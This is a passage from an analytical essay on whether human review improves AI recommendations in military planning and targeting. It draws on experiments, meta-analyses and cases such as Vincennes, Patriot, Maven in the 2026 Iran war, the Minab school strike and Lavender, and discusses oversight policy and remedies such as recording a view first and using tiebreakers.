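The experiments are good evidence against the common assumption that military personnel will approve whatever a machine recommends. But Shereshevsky calls them a single study with clear limitations. Some target reviews in Gaza also reportedly took 20 seconds, which is much more hurried than answering an experimenter's questions.

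### Labels that made no difference

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which each decision had a right answer. In August and September 2024, 81 officer cadets acted as gunners operating a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger came near friendly soldiers, and decided whether to shoot. The rules of engagement required positive identification of hostile intent, so shooting was right if the stranger aimed a rifle at the soldiers and wrong if he held a camera. Some clips carried labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that marks objects on a screen. The researchers had made the labels themselves, some correct and some incorrect.

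Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed the decisions. In one set of clips, cadets were much more likely to be wrong when the stranger carried a camera, meaning they shot people who posed no threat. A correct label could have been most useful in those cases.

If an officer ignores the machine's recommendation and is right with probability *h*, then *r* = *h* and *s* = 1 − *h*, and the final accuracy is *h* whatever the value of *a*. Buying a better model would then not improve accuracy, but the officer would also be protected from a bad one. Some people who worry about automation bias might accept that trade-off.

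Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may have led the cadets to disregard them altogether. The cadets could also see the stranger, whereas a colonel reading an estimate of 200 casualties can't check it by looking, so the result is weak evidence about planning. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

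### A plan that anchored its reviewers

The clearest military example of people staying too close to a machine's plan comes from the U.S. Army War College. On 18 July 2025, a team on a course for theatre-level staff officers played a war game set in the Pacific, with access to the 2024 model GPT-4o on the Donovan platform. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using the model because of problems in earlier games. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked the model for a solution.

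The model's plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the players took thirty minutes to realise this, and even then one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." They write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The player who deferred to the machine showed automation bias. *Anchoring*, which means staying too close to the first answer seen, can affect even people who don't trust the machine at all. Suppose a staff working alone would have estimated 300 casualties for plan B. If it sees the model's figure of 200 first, it may raise the estimate only to 230 and believe it has checked the figure thoroughly. This counts as a failure to correct in the formula, even though the staff changed the answer.

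One game can't establish how often this happens. No second team received an equally flawed plan from a respected colonel, and such a plan might have anchored players just as firmly. The players eventually found the fault, so their *r* was not zero, but in a faster battle, finding it that late could have been as bad as never finding it.

Timing may help explain why the War College team deferred while the cadets at West Point mostly kept to their own answers. The cadets had committed to their answers before they saw any advice, whereas the team saw the model's plan before it had one of its own. But the task, the people and the time available also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

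### Vincennes and Patriot

Human review can replace a correct machine judgment with a wrong one. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgment.

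During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friend from foe. The established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings, and the crews failed to correct its errors.

The obvious lesson from each accident makes the other kind of accident more likely. A navy that learned from the *Vincennes* to trust the display would reduce *s* and probably *r*, and an army that learned from the Patriot to doubt it would raise both. General advice to trust machines more, or trust them less, can't solve the problem, because crews need to get better at telling which answers are wrong.

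Neither accident shows how often an officer's review improves or worsens a recommendation. They became famous because people died, and nobody has kept a comparable record of the times when a crew correctly overruled a machine or correctly left it alone. Individual reviewers were also not the only cause of the Patriot accidents. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation's procedures can tell people to trust an algorithm too much, so an operator who follows standing practice may have no bias at all.

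### What hundreds of civilian experiments found

There are many more experiments from outside the armed forces, and many of them tested the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

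On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combinations therefore did not achieve complementarity.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, much as an officer would.

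Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which similar groups of people did different tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate on each:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The formula implies that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90% accuracy on the birds, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, where accuracy fell to 69%, they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

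This is bad news for headquarters that use strong models. In DASH-3, 97% of the best tool's options were viable, compared with 48% of the crews'. That gap looks more like the hotel-review case than the bird case. The comparison isn't exact, because people can often recognise a bad plan that they couldn't have improved on. An officer who couldn't have devised a refuelling schedule may still know that one of its tankers is under repair.

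Planning involves creating as well as choosing. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and an apparent gain in tasks where they created something, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. A staff that drafts an order with a model may therefore do better than one that accepts or rejects the targets a model recommends.

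Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, covers generative AI. AI agents carry out the analysis and update it as new papers appear, and by October 2026 it held 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results because few researchers had measured the AI by itself.

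The new analysis gives less support to the earlier finding that a person and an AI do better together when the person is the stronger of the two. People with AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Complementarity requires the pair to beat whichever of them is stronger alone, so a good reviewer may gain less from a generative model than the bird experiment suggests.

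The two analyses also differ on explanations. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which is consistent with the Israeli finding that explanations made personnel more willing to use the system. But it is easier to help people improve on their own unaided performance than to help them outperform the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link between explanations and complementarity.

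Both analyses cover a wide range of experiments, so their averages can't predict what will happen in a particular headquarters. Agents extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. That analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models it covers must be weaker than those of late 2026. If stronger models widen the gap between machine and reviewer, the losses from review could grow.

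### When review helps

Review helps most when the officer has information that the model lacks. Suppose the 97% accurate model makes 30 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and 15 of them involve facts missing from its data, such as a collapsed bridge or a battalion without fuel. An officer who overrules the model only on such grounds corrects those 15 and introduces almost no new errors, which raises accuracy to about 98.5%. The officer does not have to be better than the model at the whole task, but does need the discipline to leave the other 985 recommendations alone.

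Improving a recommendation is hard because an officer rarely knows what the model has already taken into account. An officer who rates a plan lower because of bad weather may be correcting an omission, or may be counting the weather twice.

Review can also help if the model's confidence is a good guide to its errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often a person and an AI together did better than either alone. An increase in separation from 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect, was associated with a gain of about four percentage points in their joint accuracy relative to the better of the person or AI alone.

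The benefit could be larger where a model is very accurate and officers have little time. Suppose the 97% model marks 100 of its 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and these include 24 of its 30 errors. The officer with *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.05 reviews only those 100, corrects 12 and spoils about four. Accuracy rises from 97% to 97.8%, whereas reviewing all 1,000 would have lowered it to 93.7%.

Having officers review only low-confidence recommendations works if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong, but its confidence would stay high when a decoy is convincing. A headquarters that expects deception would also have to check some high-confidence recommendations, preferably against a source that the enemy has not fooled, and accept that officers will change a few correct recommendations to wrong ones.

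Dividing the work may be better than having an officer review all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations, relative to whichever of the two was stronger alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation, and in 2024 they had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance. The result makes sense, though, because an officer can't worsen the parts the model does well if those parts are left to the model.

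At the river, the model might estimate the brigade's casualties while an intelligence officer checks whether the model's data include the enemy's new bridging equipment. The colonel can then reject plan B without changing the estimate of 200 casualties, because deciding that the line is not worth those casualties does not make the estimate less accurate.

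## Whether human approval still works at high speed

Officers can correct a model's errors only if they have time to find them. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck targets faster than one officer could have checked them. Supporters of fighting at that pace argue that the side that decides faster wins.

### What speed can and cannot win

The argument goes back to John Boyd's decision cycle. Suppose the enemy at the river needs six hours to notice a change in the brigade's defence, make sense of it and issue new orders. If the brigade can change its defence every four hours, the enemy's orders will always be for a position the brigade has already left. Supporters add that rivals want the same advantage. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries.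 An army that reviews decisions slowly could then lose, however careful its review.

Faster decisions help only until some other step, such as moving troops, becomes the slowest. If a brigade's battalions need three hours to move, and a new order redirects them every hour, they would never reach a position.

Against a single target, the time available for human review depends on how long the target stays put. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stops for ten minutes. The software finds it after one minute, and the brigade's own rocket needs two minutes to prepare and fly, which leaves seven minutes for human review. A 20-minute review would let the launcher escape, but a five-minute review is fast enough, and cutting it to 20 seconds would gain nothing. If the target is a bridge, even a week's review would do little harm because the bridge can't move.

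Usually nobody knows how long a target will stay. Suppose an officer is 90% sure that a vehicle is the launcher. A two-minute check would make the officer certain, but there is a 30% chance that the vehicle will leave in the meantime. If a correct strike has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −*L*, striking immediately is worth 0.9 − 0.1*L* on average. Checking first is worth 0.63 (0.7 × 0.9), because the officer never hits the wrong vehicle but sometimes loses the right one. Checking is better when *L* is more than 2.7. Software could shorten the check, but somebody still has to judge how bad a wrong strike would be.

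Speed can also multiply errors before anyone notices them. Suppose one in a hundred records in a target database is wrong, and the first damage reports take a day to reveal the problem. A force that strikes 100 targets a day would hit about one wrong place before learning of the fault, while a force that strikes 1,000 would hit about ten.

### Maven and the first day in Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It also helps staffs classify targets, choose weapons and assemble strikes. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven uses Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. The article does not give the model's version.

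Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. That pace is consistent with what retired General Michael Kurilla, a former head of U.S. Central Command, said in the spring. Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes him as saying that the command had built a system to handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours. Neither figure separates AI's contribution from that of older data software, extra aircraft or months of planning. Target counts also do not show how much the strikes achieved.

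In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures measure how many targets the system can process, which is easy to confuse with the number of strikes. American forces did not strike 5,000 targets a day.

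A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This is the average gap between strikes, and it is the time available for each decision only if one person makes them all, one after another, on the day of the strikes. In practice, several people can review different targets at once, and a headquarters can review a fixed target weeks before a war.

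### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

If each review takes 20 minutes, 1,000 recommendations a day require 20,000 minutes of work. A day has 1,440 minutes, so about 14 reviewers must be on duty at all times. 5,000 recommendations a day would require about 69 reviewers.

| Recommendations a day | Reviewers on duty, at 20 minutes each | Time for each with 14 reviewers | Time for each with one reviewer |
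|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 20 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 | 69 | 4 minutes | 17 seconds |

These are minimum figures. Fourteen reviewers would be busy 99% of the time, so a queue would form whenever recommendations arrived in a burst. With eight-hour shifts, covering the two workloads would take about 42 and 208 people, before allowing for days off. If an imagery analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer each spent 20 minutes on every recommendation, the larger workload would take more than 600 people.

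Forty-two people is not many for a major air campaign, so a military that cannot review 1,000 recommendations a day has probably chosen not to staff the work. Reviewing 5,000 a day would be much harder. Even with more reviewers, a general who personally approves every strike has only 86 seconds for each at 1,000 a day, and must either delegate approval or trust other people's summaries.

Armed forces value Maven partly because it needs fewer people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that with Maven, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps needed 20 people in 2022 for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each target received a hundredth of the human labour. Much of the work Maven replaced was probably drudgery. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by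 hand between eight or nine systems. Cutting that work does harm only to the extent that the people doing it were also noticing mistakes.

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, told second-hand, and it does not show how many of the targets were wrong. He seems to have been working at an early stage, before anyone authorised a strike, so later reviewers could have caught his mistakes, but they might also have assumed that he had already checked the targets.

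Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. If that is right, accepting every identification would be a bad policy, because even a mediocre reviewer should improve the results. The figure is less relevant to buildings already in a target database, where the danger is an outdated record.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known dispute about hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped intelligence officers identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing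 intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both sides could be partly right, since the military was describing its rules and the officers were giving their account of what people did. The twenty seconds might also have covered only one of several checks. Outsiders cannot settle this without records of who reviewed each target, what they opened and for how long.

What the reviewers checked matters as much as how long they took. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and ten of those 100 belong to women. Checking only the target's sex catches those ten errors and misses the other 90, even if each reviewer spends ten minutes listening to the voice recording. To catch those, a reviewer needs evidence that could show that a particular man is not a militant.

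### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. It reports that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

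According to those officials, the school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. That record went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

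The officials also say some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

If the officials are right, people relied on software for a check that it did not make. That would be a serious failure involving AI, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven's ranking moved the site up the list, what the reviewers saw on their screens or how long they looked.

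According to Military Times, former officials told the news site Semafor in March that people were to blame, not AI, because people had supplied the stale data. But people also decided to trust the software with that data, so the stale data does not excuse how they used Maven.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that went astray, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Its report is not legally binding, and the U.S. State Department rejected the findings. Officials said the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior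 officials meant to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

The Minab strike is a poor example of a decision that had to be fast. The White House wanted an overwhelming first blow, and officials say this compressed the time for finalising targets. Maven cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes. Surprise may justify striking 1,000 targets at once, but they can be reviewed over a longer period beforehand. The building hit in Minab had been a school for years, so officers could have checked it well before the strike.

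The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. At 20 minutes per target and 12 hours a day, ten people could review 1,000 targets in under three days, while one person would need four weeks. The officials do not know whether such a review would have saved the school, but a reviewer who opened a recent satellite image would have had a good chance of noticing a playground.

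Slower methods have also led to mistaken strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Armed forces would have to publish comparable error rates for strikes with and without AI for the public to tell whether it has made such mistakes more common.

Software could also do some of the checking. Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already found some. The War on the Rocks essay proposes an AI that continually generates arguments against each recommendation. Such tools are the best answer to the claim that an army must choose between speed and careful review. But they need independent evidence, because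 a second program that used only the old database record would also have approved the school as a target.

### What makes an approval a judgment

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the U.S. House of Representatives that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, as reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A person may have an approval button but lack the information, time or ability to challenge the machine. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research institutions, but none from the Pentagon.

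For approval to work, the officer needs *information* that bears on whether the recommendation is wrong, including its age and at least one source the machine did not simply repeat. The officer also needs enough *time* to read that information and check whatever looks doubtful. There must be a *real alternative*, such as waiting, using a smaller weapon or striking something else. The major who could refuse a strike only after the brigade's batteries had moved out of range of the ford had little alternative. The officer also needs the *standing to refuse*, meaning that a refusal stops the strike and does not wreck the officer's career.

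An approval counts as judgment if the officer could have found a reason to refuse and refusing would have changed the outcome. The three kinds of decision below differ greatly in how easily they meet that test.

| | Planned strike on a building | Fleeting target | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Recent images and a second source | Partial and changing | Sensor tracks |
| Time | Days or weeks | Minutes | Seconds |
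| Real alternative | Wait, change the weapon or drop the target | Keep watching and risk losing it | Hold fire and risk being hit |
| Standing to refuse | Easy to provide | Needs leaders who will tolerate some escapes | Must come earlier, when choosing the automatic mode |

A planned strike can meet all four conditions, so there is little excuse for approving one in seconds. At Minab, the reviewers apparently lacked the most important information, even though another part of their government had it.

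Approving strikes on fleeting targets is harder. The War on the Rocks essay describes a hypothetical enemy commander in a compound close to a site of great cultural importance. He is responsible for many deaths, and a strike would be lawful, but he is also in secret ceasefire talks and about to leave for an unknown destination. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Software can help answer the first question faster by estimating the danger to civilians. It may have no information about the talks, and even if it did, someone would have to decide whether killing the commander was worth ending them.

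Staff can prepare for part of that decision by identifying the cultural site, briefing the commander on the talks and setting some limits in advance. The commander can then spend the last few minutes on what has changed. An officer who has only 20 seconds and knows nothing about the talks is merely authorising a choice that other people and the software have made.

In missile defence, operators may not have time to approve each shot. An operator who gets four seconds to approve each interceptor adds delay and probably very little judgment. Patriot and Aegis have long been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch on that mode. The relevant judgment comes before the engagement, when an officer decides where and when to use the automatic mode and which tracks count as threats, and considers which friendly or civilian aircraft may be nearby. That officer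 can have time, information and the option of leaving the system on manual.

This exception is narrow. An incoming missile will hit something within minutes, and an interceptor is aimed at an object in the air. Neither is true of a building on a list of recommended targets, so a military cannot justify automatic strikes on buildings by citing Patriot. Even in air defence, the earlier judgment can be bad, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed.

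### Who is responsible

Commanders must by law limit civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. Military lawyers advise them, but Lyngaas finds no explicit legal limit on where AI may be used in targeting, beyond the rule that commanders are responsible for targeting decisions. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command."

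That responsibility does not make a commander guilty whenever a strike goes wrong. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says investigators would ask whether relying on the intelligence and any AI output was reasonable. The four conditions help answer that question. A commander who had two weeks to examine a building and never asked for a recent image is harder to excuse than one who had 90 seconds to stop a missile. The UN mission applied a demanding version of this standard to Minab when it said that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target.

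A commander may act reasonably within a system that is badly run. One analyst recorded the changes at Minab in the wrong place, someone else kept the old entry in the database, and senior officials cut the reviewers and set the deadline. An inquiry that considers only the person who gave final approval may find that nobody did anything clearly unlawful and miss the decisions that made careful approval so unlikely.

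The main Pentagon policy is Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." "Appropriate" is open to interpretation, and that wording does not require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon told CNN that a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. This is true of Patriot's automatic mode only if switching on the mode counts as being in the loop.

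The directive deals with functions in weapon systems, so headquarters software that recommends a target for people to consider seems to fall outside it, unless the software is part of a weapon system. Pentagon guidelines from 2020 apply similar language about appropriate judgment to AI more widely, so policy still covers recommendations. But as CNN describes them, neither document sets a minimum review time or specifies what a reviewer must see.

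The boundary may soon matter less. Senator Joni Ernst said at a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not written for, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating." His examples included mine-hunting systems and space-based interceptors that might have 90 seconds to hit a Chinese missile. These are good reasons to set different rules for different levels of risk, but they do not show that a planned strike needs less review.

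The Pentagon's public answers to its critics mostly predate the September hearing. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Both statements are about who decides. The witnesses in September accepted that a person might give the final approval, but asked whether that person could exercise any judgment in giving it.

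### What Washington and Beijing agreed

President Trump and President Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave his account of their agreement, which The Straits Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described a narrower rule, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved.

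According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

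A shared promise could still be useful, particularly if it stops either country from letting software start a war. But keeping people "involved" is a weak commitment, and Liao warns that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations. Bessent's narrower rule would not prevent that, since the strike on Minab would have complied with it because people ordered the war with Iran.

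## What training, screen design and staff procedure can change

An officer may have the time, the evidence and the standing to refuse a recommendation and still approve a bad one. Armies can try to prevent this by changing what officers do before they see the model's answer, what the screen shows them, who signs off on the decision, and how they train. Most experiments on these measures come from medicine. Their results apply best to questions with a right answer, such as whether a column of tanks is real, and least well to choices between two defensible plans.

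### Recording a view first

Suppose the brigade's intelligence officer writes down "300 casualties" for plan B before opening the model's estimate of 200. The model's lower estimate can't influence the officer's first figure, and the staff can see from the gap of 100 that the officer or the model has missed something.

The order in which people see information affects their judgment. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary swayed participants' ratings more when they read it before other users' reviews than after. AI advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice only to 7%, though it also made them more willing to overrule the AI. A staff that doesn't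 know where the enemy will cross should record that before seeing the model's suggestion.

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation doesn't remove the AI's influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists' final estimates moved towards the AI's figure whether this made them more or less accurate, although their initial estimates carried slightly more weight than the AI's.

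Having people record their own judgment before seeing the AI's does not always improve the result. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a customised GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's view first scored 85% and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% without AI. That three-point difference was not statistically significant, but the doctors who saw the model's view first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored nearly 90%, so doctors who kept their first opinion were often passing over a better one from the model.

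The procedure added about a minute per case in that trial. A staff that did its whole mission analysis by hand first would lose most of the time the model saves. A quicker version would have the colonel write three lines: the enemy's most likely move, the worst risk and the plan he favours, though even this may become a formality. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which committing to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also describes an experiment with 373 people in which three ways of forcing reflection all failed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective measures the most frustrating.

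In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge separately. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, and the first is never asked to reconsider. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. In all ten, this arrangement beat the usual one, in which the AI advises and a person decides. The overall gain was about 4.5 percentage points.

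Having an independent second person settle disagreements between the first person and the AI worked better than showing the first person the AI's advice, because people usually keep their first answer. When a correct AI contradicted them, advised people adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people did better, keeping their own right answer in 80% of disagreements, while the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47%. The method therefore helps only if the AI is usually right, as it was 77% of the time in these data. It also required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

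For a yes-or-no question, if each officer is right with probability *h*, the model is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then

final accuracy = *h*² + 2*ah*(1 − *h*)

If both officers are right, the answer is right whatever the model says. If only one is, the model settles it.

| Each officer alone | With a 90% model | With a 97% model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
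| 80% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 98.5% |

If the model is right 97% of the time, having a second officer settle disagreements between the first officer and the model beats using the model alone only if each officer is right more than about 85% of the time. This assumes that the officers and the model make errors independently, which is optimistic in war. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) points out that in screening for eye disease, a tiebreaker can correct only those AI errors that the human readers don't share. Similarly, if a decoy fools both the first officer and the model, they agree, and nobody calls the second officer.

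### What the screen shows

An officer shown a single recommendation tends to just accept or reject it. Showing several plans, each built for a different purpose, should make the officer think about the purpose. For the river, a screen might offer the best plan for holding the line, the best for delaying the enemy two days and the best for keeping the brigade fit to fight next week. The second would add the fighting withdrawal to the officer's options. Three such plans take three times as long to read, though. Players in the Mosaic Warfare games had three options and accepted most of them without much questioning, so the number of plans is probably less important than how much they differ.

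The nearest experimental evidence concerns how AI advice is worded. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or police to mental health crises. When a biased AI recommended an action, they chose police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without it. A headquarters could similarly have its software display "bridging equipment near the ford" instead of "choose plan B". The drawback is that officers could also ignore accurate flags.

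Adding sources and reasons to a recommendation helps only if they make it easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes that this is why AI has helped doctors find cancers in images but not reason through whole cases. A doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at one spot, while checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one.

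The date of a satellite image, with a link to the image, is more useful to a targeting officer than a paragraph of reasons from the AI, which may even do harm. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) warns that a model's invented reasons tend to match what the user expects and can make people accept more wrong recommendations.

The screen should also show the system's known limits. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the CSET study, gives the example of software that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston and might fail in Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs. A note such as "Never tested on night crossings" would be useful beside an estimate of the chance of holding a river. Someone has to test the model first and update the note whenever the model changes.

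### Turning the model on a human plan

The staff can also write the plan and have the model criticise it, as the 101st Airborne brigade's executive officer did at Fort Polk. A foolish objection from the model wastes a few minutes, which is less harmful than a foolish plan that may reach the battalions. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, an American intelligence programme developing software to challenge analysts' conclusions in this way.

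Everett and colleagues provide some evidence that it works. Their model compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and criticised both. After doctors who had written their own answers first read this critique, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

They also found that the model anchored on the doctor's diagnoses. Its instructions were to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had the doctor's answer and 3% of the time when it did not. A staff that pastes in plan A and asks for an independent opinion may get back an improved version of plan A. It would do better to give one session only the division's order and the intelligence, and use a second session to criticise the plan. The study used GPT-4, which is an old model, but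 any headquarters can repeat the comparison on its current model in an afternoon.

This remedy saves the least staff time, because people still do the planning. That is also its attraction for anyone worried about their skills.

### An officer's name on each product

When several people glance at a model's draft, each can assume that another has checked it. The remedy is to make one officer responsible for checking each product, such as the intelligence chief for the enemy estimate and the supply chief for the fuel tables. Sánchez passes on a medical ethicist's advice that would suit these officers too. Clinicians should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, other than that the system produced it, and should write that reason down.

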